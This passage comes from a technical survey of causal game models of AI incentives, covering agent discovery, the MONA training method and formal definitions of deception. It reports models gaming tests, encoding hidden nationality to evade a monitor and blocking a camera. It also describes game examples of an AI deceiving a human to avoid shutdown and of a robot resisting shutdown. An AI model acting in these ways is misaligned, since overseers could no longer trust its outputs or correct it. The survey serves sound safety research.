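This removes the program's reason to change the user's opinions, but the posts may still change them by accident. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) therefore uses a broader notion of incentive that includes such side effects. The graph also can't distinguish an instrumental control incentive from an intention. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), both have the same graphical test, but intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas the incentive concerns whether control over the variable would matter to an optimal policy.

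When an agent acts repeatedly, some researchers apply the tests to one action at a time. *MONA* (2025) does this for a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. When choosing an action under this method, the agent has a control incentive on the next state and on these two rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which also counts later rewards, it has one on every later state and reward.

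None of the four tests measures how strong an incentive is. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) expresses the value of information as a ratio. For a buyer offered a used car that may be a lemon, the value of perfect information is 2. An uninformed buyer has to treat good and bad cars alike, although the right choice is to buy a good one and decline a bad one.

### A seller who is better off not knowing

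Information never has negative value for a single agent, because the agent can ignore it. Hammond and colleagues point out that this does not hold with several agents if the others know about the information.

Suppose a seller owns an item that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good item is worth 10 to the seller and 12 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to either. The price is fixed at 5.5. The seller decides whether to offer the item, and the buyer then decides whether to accept.

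If neither knows the quality, the item is worth 5 on average to the seller and 6 to the buyer, so they trade and the seller gets 5.5. Now suppose the seller learns the quality and the buyer knows this. The seller would offer only a bad item, so the buyer refuses any offer. The seller keeps the item, which is worth 5 on average. If the seller learns the quality secretly, the buyer still accepts. The seller keeps a good item and sells a bad one, for an average of (10 + 5.5)/2 = 7.75. Learning the quality is therefore worth −0.5 to the seller if the buyer knows the seller has learned it, and +2.25 if the buyer doesn't.

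| Who learns the quality | Seller's average payoff | Buyer's average payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Seller, openly | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Seller, secretly | 7.75 | −2.75 | 5 |
| Buyer, openly | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Buyer, secretly | 2.75 | 3.25 | 6 |
| Both, openly | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The buyer has the same problem. A buyer who openly learns the quality would accept only a good item, and no seller would sell one for 5.5.

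Secret information cannot hurt the agent who receives it, because the other agent's rule stays the same and the old policy is still available. This is the single-agent argument again. It breaks down when the buyer's rule can change, and the mechanised graph shows why it changes. When the seller knows the quality, there is an arrow from quality to the offer. Since the buyer sees the offer, this opens the path

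seller's rule → offer ← quality → buyer's payoff.

The seller's rule now affects what the buyer can infer from an offer. Quality passes the test for value of information, but that test covers only the paths to the seller's own payoff, so it leaves out this effect.

The loss of 0.5 also depends on which equilibrium we start from. If neither side knows the quality, there is a second Nash equilibrium in which the seller never offers because the buyer would refuse. The seller then gets 5 and loses nothing by learning the quality, since every equilibrium of the informed game also gives the seller 5. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium. An uninformed seller's offer is no evidence of quality, so we can analyse the buyer's decision separately, and the buyer should accept. The loss also depends on the price being fixed. If both sides knew the quality and could bargain, they would trade a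 good item at a price between 10 and 12.

Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1971 that public information can harm a whole market. People can insure one another against a misfortune only while they do not know whom it will strike, so an early announcement can make this insurance impossible. In the last row of the table, public knowledge of the quality similarly prevents a trade that would have raised the total payoff from 5 to 6. In 1990, Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir studied an outsider who has information relevant to a game and can sell it to the players. In our example, the outsider could charge the seller up to 2.25 for a secret report. The seller would pay nothing for a report that the buyer knows about, and would pay up to 0.5 to stop the outsider from delivering one.

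Modelling the secret cases fully needs Mishra and colleagues' theory of interventions known to only some agents.

### Why a decision matters when others can see it

The seller's offer affects the seller's payoff only through the buyer's reaction. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal, 2007) sorts the reasons an agent can have for caring about a decision into four patterns, each with its own paths in an influence diagram.

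The simplest pattern is direct effect, a directed path from the decision to the agent's own payoff that passes through no other decision. For example, going to university directly lowers the worker's payoff through its cost.

The other three patterns work through another agent's reaction. Suppose Ann decides first and Bob later. A directed path must run from Ann's decision to Bob's, so that he can learn something about what she did, and another from Bob's decision to Ann's payoff, so that she cares how he reacts. Bob also needs a reason to react, which requires a further path to his own payoff.

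| Pattern | Path that gives Bob a reason to react | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ann's decision → Bob's payoff, avoiding Bob's decision | A seller adds a guarantee |
| Signalling | Ann's decision ← X → Bob's payoff | A worker gets a degree |
| Revealing or denying | Ann's decision → R ← X → Bob's payoff, where Bob observes R | A seller allows an inspection |

Each arrow in the table can stand for a chain of arrows, and what Bob observes must not block the path. In signalling, X must also matter to Ann, because otherwise she has no reason to vary her action with X. Manipulation is a technical term here and need not involve deception, unlike the manipulation by AI systems that worries safety researchers. For example, a guarantee openly makes the item worth more to the buyer.

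In the job market, the worker's decision has a direct effect and can also signal the worker's temperament, through G ← T → F. There is no manipulation, because the degree itself has no value to the firm. Hammond and colleagues describe another job for which the firm cares only whether the worker has studied. An arrow from G to F then replaces the one from T to F, which removes signalling and introduces manipulation. The game trees for the two jobs have the same shape and differ only in the firm's payoffs.

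Revealing and denying differ from signalling because Ann need not know X herself. Suppose the seller does not know the quality and may let an inspector publish a report. If the inspector publishes it, both sides learn the quality and the seller ends up with 5 on average. If the seller refuses, they trade and the seller ends up with 5.5. Refusing does not hurt the seller because the buyer learns nothing about quality from the refusal of a seller who does not know it. If the seller did know the quality, refusing would be a signal, and the buyer might conclude that the quality is low.

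Pfeffer and Gal also proved that if none of the four patterns applies to a decision, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, provided that agents don't base their choices on information that makes no difference to their payoffs. Without this condition, a firm might hire people with red hair even though hair color doesn't affect its payoff, which would give workers a reason to dye their hair. PyCID, the software library that accompanies the work of Hammond and colleagues, can search a diagram for the patterns.

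The patterns make finer distinctions than the test for instrumental control. Because of the path G → J → W, that test never rules out an incentive for the worker to influence the firm's decision. But if the firm's payoff depended only on whether it hires, a rational firm would have no use for the degree, and none of the three indirect patterns would apply.

### Incentives in a rational outcome

Hammond and colleagues propose extending the four incentives to games by asking whether an agent has a given incentive on a variable in at least one rational outcome. One could also ask whether the agent has it in every rational outcome, or consider only the outcomes that meet a stricter definition of equilibrium.

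We can try this on the job market by holding the other side's rule fixed in each equilibrium and applying the single-agent definitions.

| Incentive | Nobody goes to university | Half of the hard-working go | Everybody goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker responds to temperament | No | No | No |
| Firm responds to the degree | No | No | No |
| Worker controls the firm's decision | Only if the firm would reject some graduates | Yes | Yes |

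The middle column has a "no" because a response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond. Both sides do respond in that equilibrium, where only hard-working people go to university, but each also has an optimal policy that doesn't. Hard-working people are indifferent about going, so the worker would do equally well by never going, regardless of temperament. The firm would do equally well by hiring everybody.

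The graph allows all three incentives, and they would arise with other numbers. If going to university lowered a lazy worker's payoff by 6 instead of 2, there would be an equilibrium in which only hard-working workers go and the firm hires only graduates. Both response incentives would then exist, because the worker and the firm would each do worse by ignoring what they observe.

Holding the other side's rule fixed works for changes made in secret. When the other side knows about the change, one has to compare the equilibria before and after it. Holding the buyer's rule fixed would give the seller a positive value of information even if the buyer knew that the seller had learned the quality. But the seller's equilibrium payoff is either 5 or 5.5 before learning the quality openly, and only 5 afterwards. Learning openly therefore doesn't help the seller in any equilibrium, and it hurts if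 the two sides were trading.

The definitions for games are still proposals. Hammond and colleagues leave the general extension to several agents and decisions to future work, and warn that it is "by no means trivial". In their example, a human and a robot share a payoff that depends on preferences only the human knows. Hammond and colleagues take all moves as given except one by the robot, leaving a single decision to which the existing tests apply. The robot can have a response incentive on the human's preferences, through what the human has just done, and an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. This analysis does not show whether the human would behave differently in order to teach the robot, which is a question about signalling.

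For a single agent with several decisions, more is known about value of information than about the other incentives. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* covers diagrams where one can optimise the decisions one at a time, starting from the last. The agent with two buttons is a simple exception, since the best rule for each button depends on the rule for the other. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) addresses such cases, though, judging by its title, it offers only progress towards a complete test. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses Koller and Milch's test to find which of a single agent's decisions rely on one another.

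For games with several agents, there are proofs about which decision rules depend on which mechanisms, and about the four reasoning patterns. These results can show that an agent has no reason to care about a decision, or that nothing outside a certain part of the game affects it. But one still has to solve the game to determine whether more information or control would leave the agent better off.

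## Finding the agents in a system and modelling training as a game, 2022 to 2026

The incentive tests start from a diagram that already marks the decisions and shows which payoffs belong to whom. Such a diagram is easy to draw for a worker and a firm, but harder for a machine-learning system made of several programs trained in stages. A wrong diagram leads to wrong conclusions about what the system has reason to influence. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a way to find the decisions and payoffs by experiment.

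Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm, for example, usually changes its price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. An earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly as pursuing an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent. The definition also fails for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because that behaviour is already so short to describe that supposing an objective can't shorten it.

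### The mouse on the ice

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and goes left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise on the opposite side (X). The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The payoff U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U, and a mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability

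$$0.75 \cdot 0.9 + 0.25 \cdot 0.1 = 0.70$$

Suppose we did not know which of the three variables is a decision and which is a payoff. We would need to experiment on the mechanism variables: $\Pi_D$, the mouse's rule for choosing a side; $\Theta_X$, which contains p; and $\Theta_U$, which contains q. The mouse must be able to find out about each change, so we put it through the same grid many times, apply the change in every trial, and wait until its behaviour settles. In a causal game, this is a pre-policy intervention. A change made in a single later trial, too late for the mouse to adapt, is a post-policy intervention.

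| Ice (p) | Cheese (q) | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | The mouse learns to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

For each pair of variables, the first algorithm changes one while holding all variables outside the pair fixed, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other changes. The last two rows of the table give the arrows $\Theta_U \to \Pi_D$ and $\Theta_X \to \Pi_D$. Forcing the mouse to go left changes neither the ice nor the cheese, so there are no arrows from $\Pi_D$ to $\Theta_U$ or $\Theta_X$.

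The mouse responds to the ice and the cheese, but it cares about its position only as a way of reaching the cheese. To detect this, we repeat the experiments with some links cut.

- We give the mouse cheese with a fixed probability wherever it ends up, which cuts the link from X to U. The mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means.
- Nothing is downstream of U, so there is no link to cut there, and the mouse still responds to changes in q.
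- We put the mouse on a random side whatever it chooses, which cuts the link from D to X. The mouse stops responding to q, so it had been responding because of what its choice would bring about.

An arrow is terminal if the response survives when we cut the links out of the variable we changed, but disappears when we cut the links out of the variable that responds. Here only $\Theta_U \to \Pi_D$ is terminal. The second algorithm marks a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, as a payoff if one leaves it, and as chance otherwise. Decisions and payoffs connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In this example, the algorithm finds one agent, whose decision is D and whose payoff is U.

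### When the method gives the right answer

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the two algorithms together recover the graph of a causal game exactly, including which decisions and payoffs belong to the same agent.

1. If we join each decision to the payoffs of the same agent that lie downstream of it, each agent's decisions and payoffs form one connected group, separate from everybody else's.
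2. Agents play best responses after every change of mechanism, even in situations that do not arise.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch rules without a reason.
4. Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
5. Experimenters can impose any deterministic rule on any variable, and the agents can respond to it.

A third algorithm does the reverse, drawing the mechanised graph from the game's graph using Koller and Milch's test of relevance. Under the same assumptions, the second and third algorithms undo each other if every mechanism with incoming arrows from other mechanisms has at least one such arrow that is terminal.

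Kenton and colleagues also assume that the equations of the whole system have exactly one solution, which excludes the job market because it has many equilibria. But their experiments fix every rule except one, so the agent under study responds to known behaviour from everyone else, and the loop between worker and firm does not arise. An experimenter could probably still identify the worker and the firm as agents, but could not use the result to predict which equilibrium they will reach.

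The first assumption excludes more interesting cases. Suppose a teacher chooses how to mark, and students decide how hard to study. The teacher cares how much the students learn but not what marks they get. If we hold the students' rule fixed, the marking has no effect on the teacher's payoff, so the teacher has no reason to respond to anything, and the algorithm classifies the teacher's decision as chance. The teacher influences the students only because they know the marking rule and adapt to it. A developer who sets the rewards for training a program is in a similar position, so the method could miss the developer.

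### Training and the boundary of the agent

Training can produce the arrow $\Theta_U \to \Pi_D$ even if the agent does not think ahead or understand why its policy works. Kenton and colleagues show this with a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines. Its policy in the second round depends on what it won in the first, which depends on how often the machines pay out. If we leave the first round's choice and winnings out of the graph, an arrow remains from the payout rates to the second round's policy. Merging the two rounds then gives $\Theta_U \to \Pi_D$.

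In a causal game, training is therefore the process that selects a decision rule. The developer sets the rewards and the environment, which are parameter variables, and the trained policy is the response to them. Interventions before training are pre-policy, and if the policy is frozen after training, all later interventions are post-policy.

So whether something is an agent can depend on whether we count the process that made it. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat on the wall behaves as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its actions. They count the training process as an agent,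 but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

The answers to causal questions also depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose we replace the mouse with a program that learned to go right, and then move the cheese so that q = 0.1. If the system excludes further training, the program still goes right and gets the cheese 30% of the time. If the system includes further training, the program learns to go left and gets the cheese 70% of the time.

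Leaving training out of the diagram can also hide an incentive. Everitt and colleagues proposed fixing the program that recommends posts by rewarding it for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers fit those predictions to past clicks, a change in how posts affect people's opinions changes the data, which changes the formula for predicted clicks and so the policy the program learns. The program then adapts to the way it influences people, although the single-agent diagram shows no incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues probably had another way of making the predictions in mind, but their diagram is the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of chance and payoff variables. Hammond and colleagues build that condition into causal games.

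A similar problem arises within a single training method called actor-critic. One program, the critic, predicts the reward of each possible action, and another, the actor, chooses the action the critic rates highest. The critic's payoff depends on how accurate its predictions are. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned the incentive tests because a reasonable-looking diagram with the critic as the only agent shows no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, even though the system as a whole clearly tries to get reward. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms find two agents, so the single-agent tests don't apply. A coarser diagram that merges the actor and critic into one agent does show the incentive.

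### A person who corrects the system

In the simplest kind of oversight, a person can override the system's decisions, so the outcome depends on both the decision and the override. Kenton and colleagues' graph for this case has an arrow from the override's mechanism to the system's decision rule, because a system with information about how people override it can usually do better by using that information. If the person also chooses when to override in response to the system's policy, the two rules form a loop like the one between worker and firm.

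In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot are both players from the start and share a payoff. Hammond and colleagues draw this as a game of three time steps. At each step both act, the state of the world changes, and a reward follows that only the human observes. The robot therefore has to infer the human's preferences from what the human does.

Sharing a payoff doesn't guarantee that this works. Suppose the human wants tea or coffee, each with probability 1/2, and can press one of two unlabelled buttons. The robot sees the button and brings a drink. Both get 1 if it is the right drink and 0 if not. The game has three kinds of equilibria:

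| Equilibrium | What the human does | What the robot does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left means tea | Presses left for tea, right for coffee | Follows this convention | 1 |
| Left means coffee | Presses left for coffee, right for tea | Follows this convention | 1 |
| The buttons mean nothing | Presses without regard to taste | Ignores the button | 1/2 |

In the last equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing alone. The robot has a response incentive on the human's preferences only in the other two equilibria. If developers train the robot with people who use left for tea, then freeze it and give it to people who use left for coffee, it always brings the wrong drink.

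Kenton and colleagues' method fails on this kind of game because two agents with a common payoff violate the first assumption. The mechanised graph is correct, but the second algorithm attributes all the decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that future work might separate the agents by looking for loops of dependence between decision rules, since a single agent with a good enough memory has no such loops.

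### Rewarding approval instead of results

Sometimes the system's interests differ from the overseer's, and the overseer may not be able to tell good behaviour from bad. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. It can take several steps, as when a system weakens a check and later benefits from the weakness. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed the training method MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks even when nobody can detect them.

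Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its immediate reward plus everything expected to follow. MONA keeps only the immediate reward $r^I$ and adds an approval $r^A$, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later:

$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i) + E\Big[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state and $a_i$ the action at step $i$. This removes the agent's control incentive on later rewards. The agent can still plan ahead, but it learns only plans whose steps look good to the overseer.

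Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, with the same rewards for both. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were correct, but nothing checked whether they covered the hard cases. In ten training runs, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all have the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained this way got a higher reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it explored.

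In another setting, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan using only its summary. The researchers created synthetic data in which the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. An applicant's income and expenses pointed to the correct decision only 70% of the time, so a model could reach at most 70% accuracy without using nationality. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

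Models trained by both methods learned to avoid the penalty almost entirely, but the ordinarily trained model scored higher than was possible without using nationality. The researchers then intervened on nationality, leaving the rest of each application unchanged. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change. The ordinary model had learned to pass on nationality through tone. It described a teacher's finances favourably when she was Welsh and doubtfully when she was English, although in both cases she earned 61,468 dollars and spent 61,113.

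The monitor may have had little to do with this. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The last setting was a grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole, earning a reward of 1 for each box. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. With noise added to the approval, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well, but over a range of horizons they still performed well without blocking the camera.

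### Where the approval comes from

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loans by having a frozen copy of the model read each summary and decide, then using the result as the approval. The hidden signals returned because the summarizer learned which tone would sway the frozen copy. In game terms, the summarizer learned a best response to the frozen copy's fixed rule.

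An outside forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer asks a prediction market how good a summary is, traders may notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without mentioning why. The overseer then approves the hack without understanding it. An overseer who revised the approvals after seeing results from earlier training runs would also make approval depend on outcomes again. The proof about incentives covers one agent facing a fixed approval rule, not an overseer who adapts.

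MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. It doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that returns the answers listed in the tests, and it can't guarantee that an agent never stumbles on a multi-step hack. A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, though. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

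The main drawback of MONA is that the agent will probably not discover good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. If the approval is an expert's correct estimate of the reward that would follow if the expert took over, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But it would probably not find a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first.

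The researchers also tested two agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions, where each had the higher spending limit in half of them. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try signalling their limits, for example by opening with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. But they always returned to bidding up to their limits, the same equilibrium that MONA reached. The researchers blame the training set-up, so the experiment is only weak evidence that ordinary training does not lead to collusion.

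### Is the goal in the system or in the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system pursues a goal. They mainly criticize a measure proposed by Matt MacDermott and colleagues in 2024, which scores how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it maximizes a given payoff. They say the score describes how well the chosen model fits the system. For example, a mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the modeller has to decide which of these to use as the payoff. And if every path leads the mouse into a black hole, random movement looks the same as perfect pursuit of the black hole.

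MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any payoff it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this result settles the black-hole case, because whether the mouse "affects" the payoff depends on how we formalize the situation.

Kenton and colleagues had already accepted part of the argument. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer then reads correctly or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the payoff. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, and the payoff if we leave out the reading. These answers don't contradict one another, because the mechanism variables mean different things in each graph. But once we have chosen the variables and the possible interventions, the experiments have definite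 results.

Experiments can also answer some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or an end to its hunger, we could feed it beforehand and see whether it still goes for the cheese. To find out whether it is drawn to the black hole, we could remove the hole on one side. Such experiments can rule out some goals, but they can't give a complete list, since we can always distinguish the mouse's goals more finely.

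Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection is that the causal approach to measuring goals assumes that other agents' decisions do not affect an agent's payoff. In their example, two mice smell the same cheese and move at the same time. If they compete, each mouse's payoff depends on both choices, and a mouse that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the modeller then has to make an assumption about whether the mice cooperate, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents, but accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state the assumptions.

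The objection applies to single-agent diagrams. Causal games allow any payoff to depend on any decision, and Kenton and colleagues' experiments don't require us to solve the game. We hold one mouse's rule fixed, move the cheese, and see whether the other mouse adapts. This is easy if the mice are programs, because we can freeze one, but much harder with people or firms, whose rules an experimenter can rarely dictate.

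## Deception and manipulation in structural causal games

A mouse that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing. To tell, we need to know what it wants and whether it is trying to make the other mouse believe something false. One common philosophical account defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that you do not hold yourself. Applying this definition to a computer program seems to require a theory of machine minds. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues at Imperial College London have tried to avoid needing one by defining belief and intention in terms of behaviour, using the counterfactuals of a structural causal game.

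### An incentive to deceive

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's first attempt to analyse deception, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), left out belief and intention. In its example, a human can shut down an AI system. The system is equally likely to share the human's preferences (V = 1) or not (V = −1), and it knows which. It either helps people (D = 1) or doesn't (D = −1). The human sees this choice and either leaves the system running (H = 1) or shuts it down (H = −1). The system's payoff is VD + 10H, and the human's is VH.

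If the system helped only when V = 1, the human would shut down any system that didn't help. A system with V = −1 would then do better by helping, which gives it 9 instead of −9. So in one equilibrium, the system always helps and the human never shuts it down. The human's average payoff is 0, whereas a human who could see V would get 1.

Ward and colleagues say that the system has an incentive to deceive the human about V in an equilibrium if three conditions hold:

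- Some worse policy for the system would have changed the human's decision, whichever best response the human then chose.
- The system would have no such influence if the human could see V.
- The human acts differently in the equilibrium from a human who can see V.

All three hold here. The paper also proves that if the system affects the human's payoff only through the human's decision, the human does best when the system's policy is truthful, meaning it leads the human to act as though they could see V.

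These conditions cover more than most people would call deception. In another example, an AI system is rewarded for accurately predicting a diamond's location, and its most accurate predictions are coordinates that its operator can't understand, so the operator has to guess whether the diamond is still in the vault. The system gains nothing from a wrong guess, but it has an incentive to deceive the operator in this sense, because a plainer report would have led to a different guess. A broad definition is useful to someone who wants a guarantee that a system never misleads anybody, but it doesn't distinguish bad explanations from lies.

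### Belief, intention and deception

The later account therefore requires intention. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli first published it as an extended abstract, *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023), and then at greater length, with Tom Everitt, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Their main example is a signalling game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it knows its type. It defends or retreats, and an opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

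In one equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only a signaller that retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. The opponent learns nothing from seeing the signaller defend, and not attacking is the right choice nine times in ten.

Let e be a setting, that is, one combination of values for the background variables, and let φ be a statement such as "the signaller is strong". The definitions for a signaller S and a target T are:

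- **Belief.** Add an arrow to the game so that T can see whether φ is true. T believes φ if it acts as it would on seeing that φ is true, and would have acted differently on seeing that φ is false:

$$D^T(e) = D^T_{\phi\ \text{true}}(e) \neq D^T_{\phi\ \text{false}}(e)$$

- **Intention.** S intends to influence T's decision if this is the reason for S's own choice. If the effect on T had been certain anyway, S would have chosen differently.
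- **Deception.** S deceives T about φ if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes φ although φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

Philosophers call this kind of belief acceptance, meaning that T acts as though it were sure. The opponent doesn't attack a weak signaller. It would do the same if it knew the signaller was strong, but would attack if it knew the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The weak signaller defends to prevent an attack, since it would retreat if it were safe. It also doesn't believe that it is strong, because it defends whatever its type. It therefore deceives the opponent. A strong signaller also defends, but the opponent's belief about it is true.

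Some ways of misleading people should not count as deception. For example, one submarine may honestly report a minefield's position to another, but noise may garble the message. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time may call a ball in when it was out.

| Case | Intends the decision that the false belief leads to | Target has a false belief | Does not share the belief | Deception |
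|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signaller defends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise garbles an honest message | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Umpire makes a mistake | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Operator can't read the coordinates and guesses wrong | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row is the diamond example, which the 2022 conditions include and these exclude.

### Intending an outcome in one situation and not in another

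The 2023 abstract adds that an agent intends to bring about the best possible outcome of whatever it influences, an idea from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. *The Reasons that Agents Act* shows where this idea fails. Suppose a program that recommends videos gets a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the program, although it can't make this happen. By the older definition, the program intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user is asleep.

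The new definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative $\hat\pi$. We pick some outcomes Y and some settings W, and guarantee that in those settings Y comes out as it would under π. The agent intentionally causes these outcomes if the alternative then becomes at least as good as π was:

$$E_{\pi}[U] \le E_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\big]$$

and if this fails for any smaller choice of outcomes or settings. The second requirement removes side effects. Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process, would not have needed the fire if the payment had been certain, but he would still have wanted it if the car had been doomed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money and did not intend to destroy the car. Means to an end do count as intended. If a robot resists shutdown because it could not otherwise fetch the coffee, it intends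 to stay switched on.

In the signalling game, always defending earns the signaller 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 2 = 2.9. The honest policy, in which a weak signaller retreats, earns 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 1 = 2.8. If we guarantee that the opponent does not attack a weak signaller, the honest policy earns 3. So the signaller intentionally prevents an attack when it is weak. When it is strong, it would defend anyway, so the minimality requirement excludes that case.

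Naming the settings matters in the game's other kind of equilibrium, where the signaller always retreats and the opponent attacks only a signaller that defends. A weak signaller prefers to retreat, and the opponent spares it because it believes the signaller is strong. On a natural reading of the 2023 wording, intention belongs to the policy as a whole, so the weak signaller deceives the opponent by retreating. Under the 2024 definition, only a strong signaller retreats in order to prevent an attack, and there is no deception because the opponent's belief about a strong signaller is true.

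The graphical test for intention is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive. Ward and colleagues prove it for a single decision, but we can apply it to the signaller by fixing the opponent's decision rule. Deception therefore requires a path from the signaller's decision through the target's decision to the signaller's payoff, and the target must be unable to see whether φ is true. The job-market graph allows deception because the degree affects the worker's payoff through the firm's decision and the firm can't see temperament.

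### Reading intentions from behaviour

An observer rarely knows a program's payoffs. The 2024 account therefore has a behavioural version, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. The two versions agree if the agent maximizes its expected payoff after every intervention and changes policy only for a strict gain.

One test used agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had not been running to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change its route.

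Ward and colleagues also tried the method on the language model GPT-4. They told it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user's message already contained the word, and continued when the user said "apple" instead. It therefore intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

Another case shows how the method can give misleading results. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. This difficulty seems general, because the usual way to guarantee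 an outcome in a conversation is to mention it in the prompt, which also gives the model other information. These were single prompts to one model, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how often models have such intentions.

### Rewarding only some causal routes

If developers don't want a program to use a person's opinions as a means to its reward, they could penalize changes in opinion, but then they would have to decide which changes are bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to remove the incentive instead. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to exploit. Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration and $\bar a$ a default action. The program then maximizes

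$$E\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

This is the program's payoff if it takes action a while Z develops as it would have under the default. Changing Z no longer increases the program's payoff, so it has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

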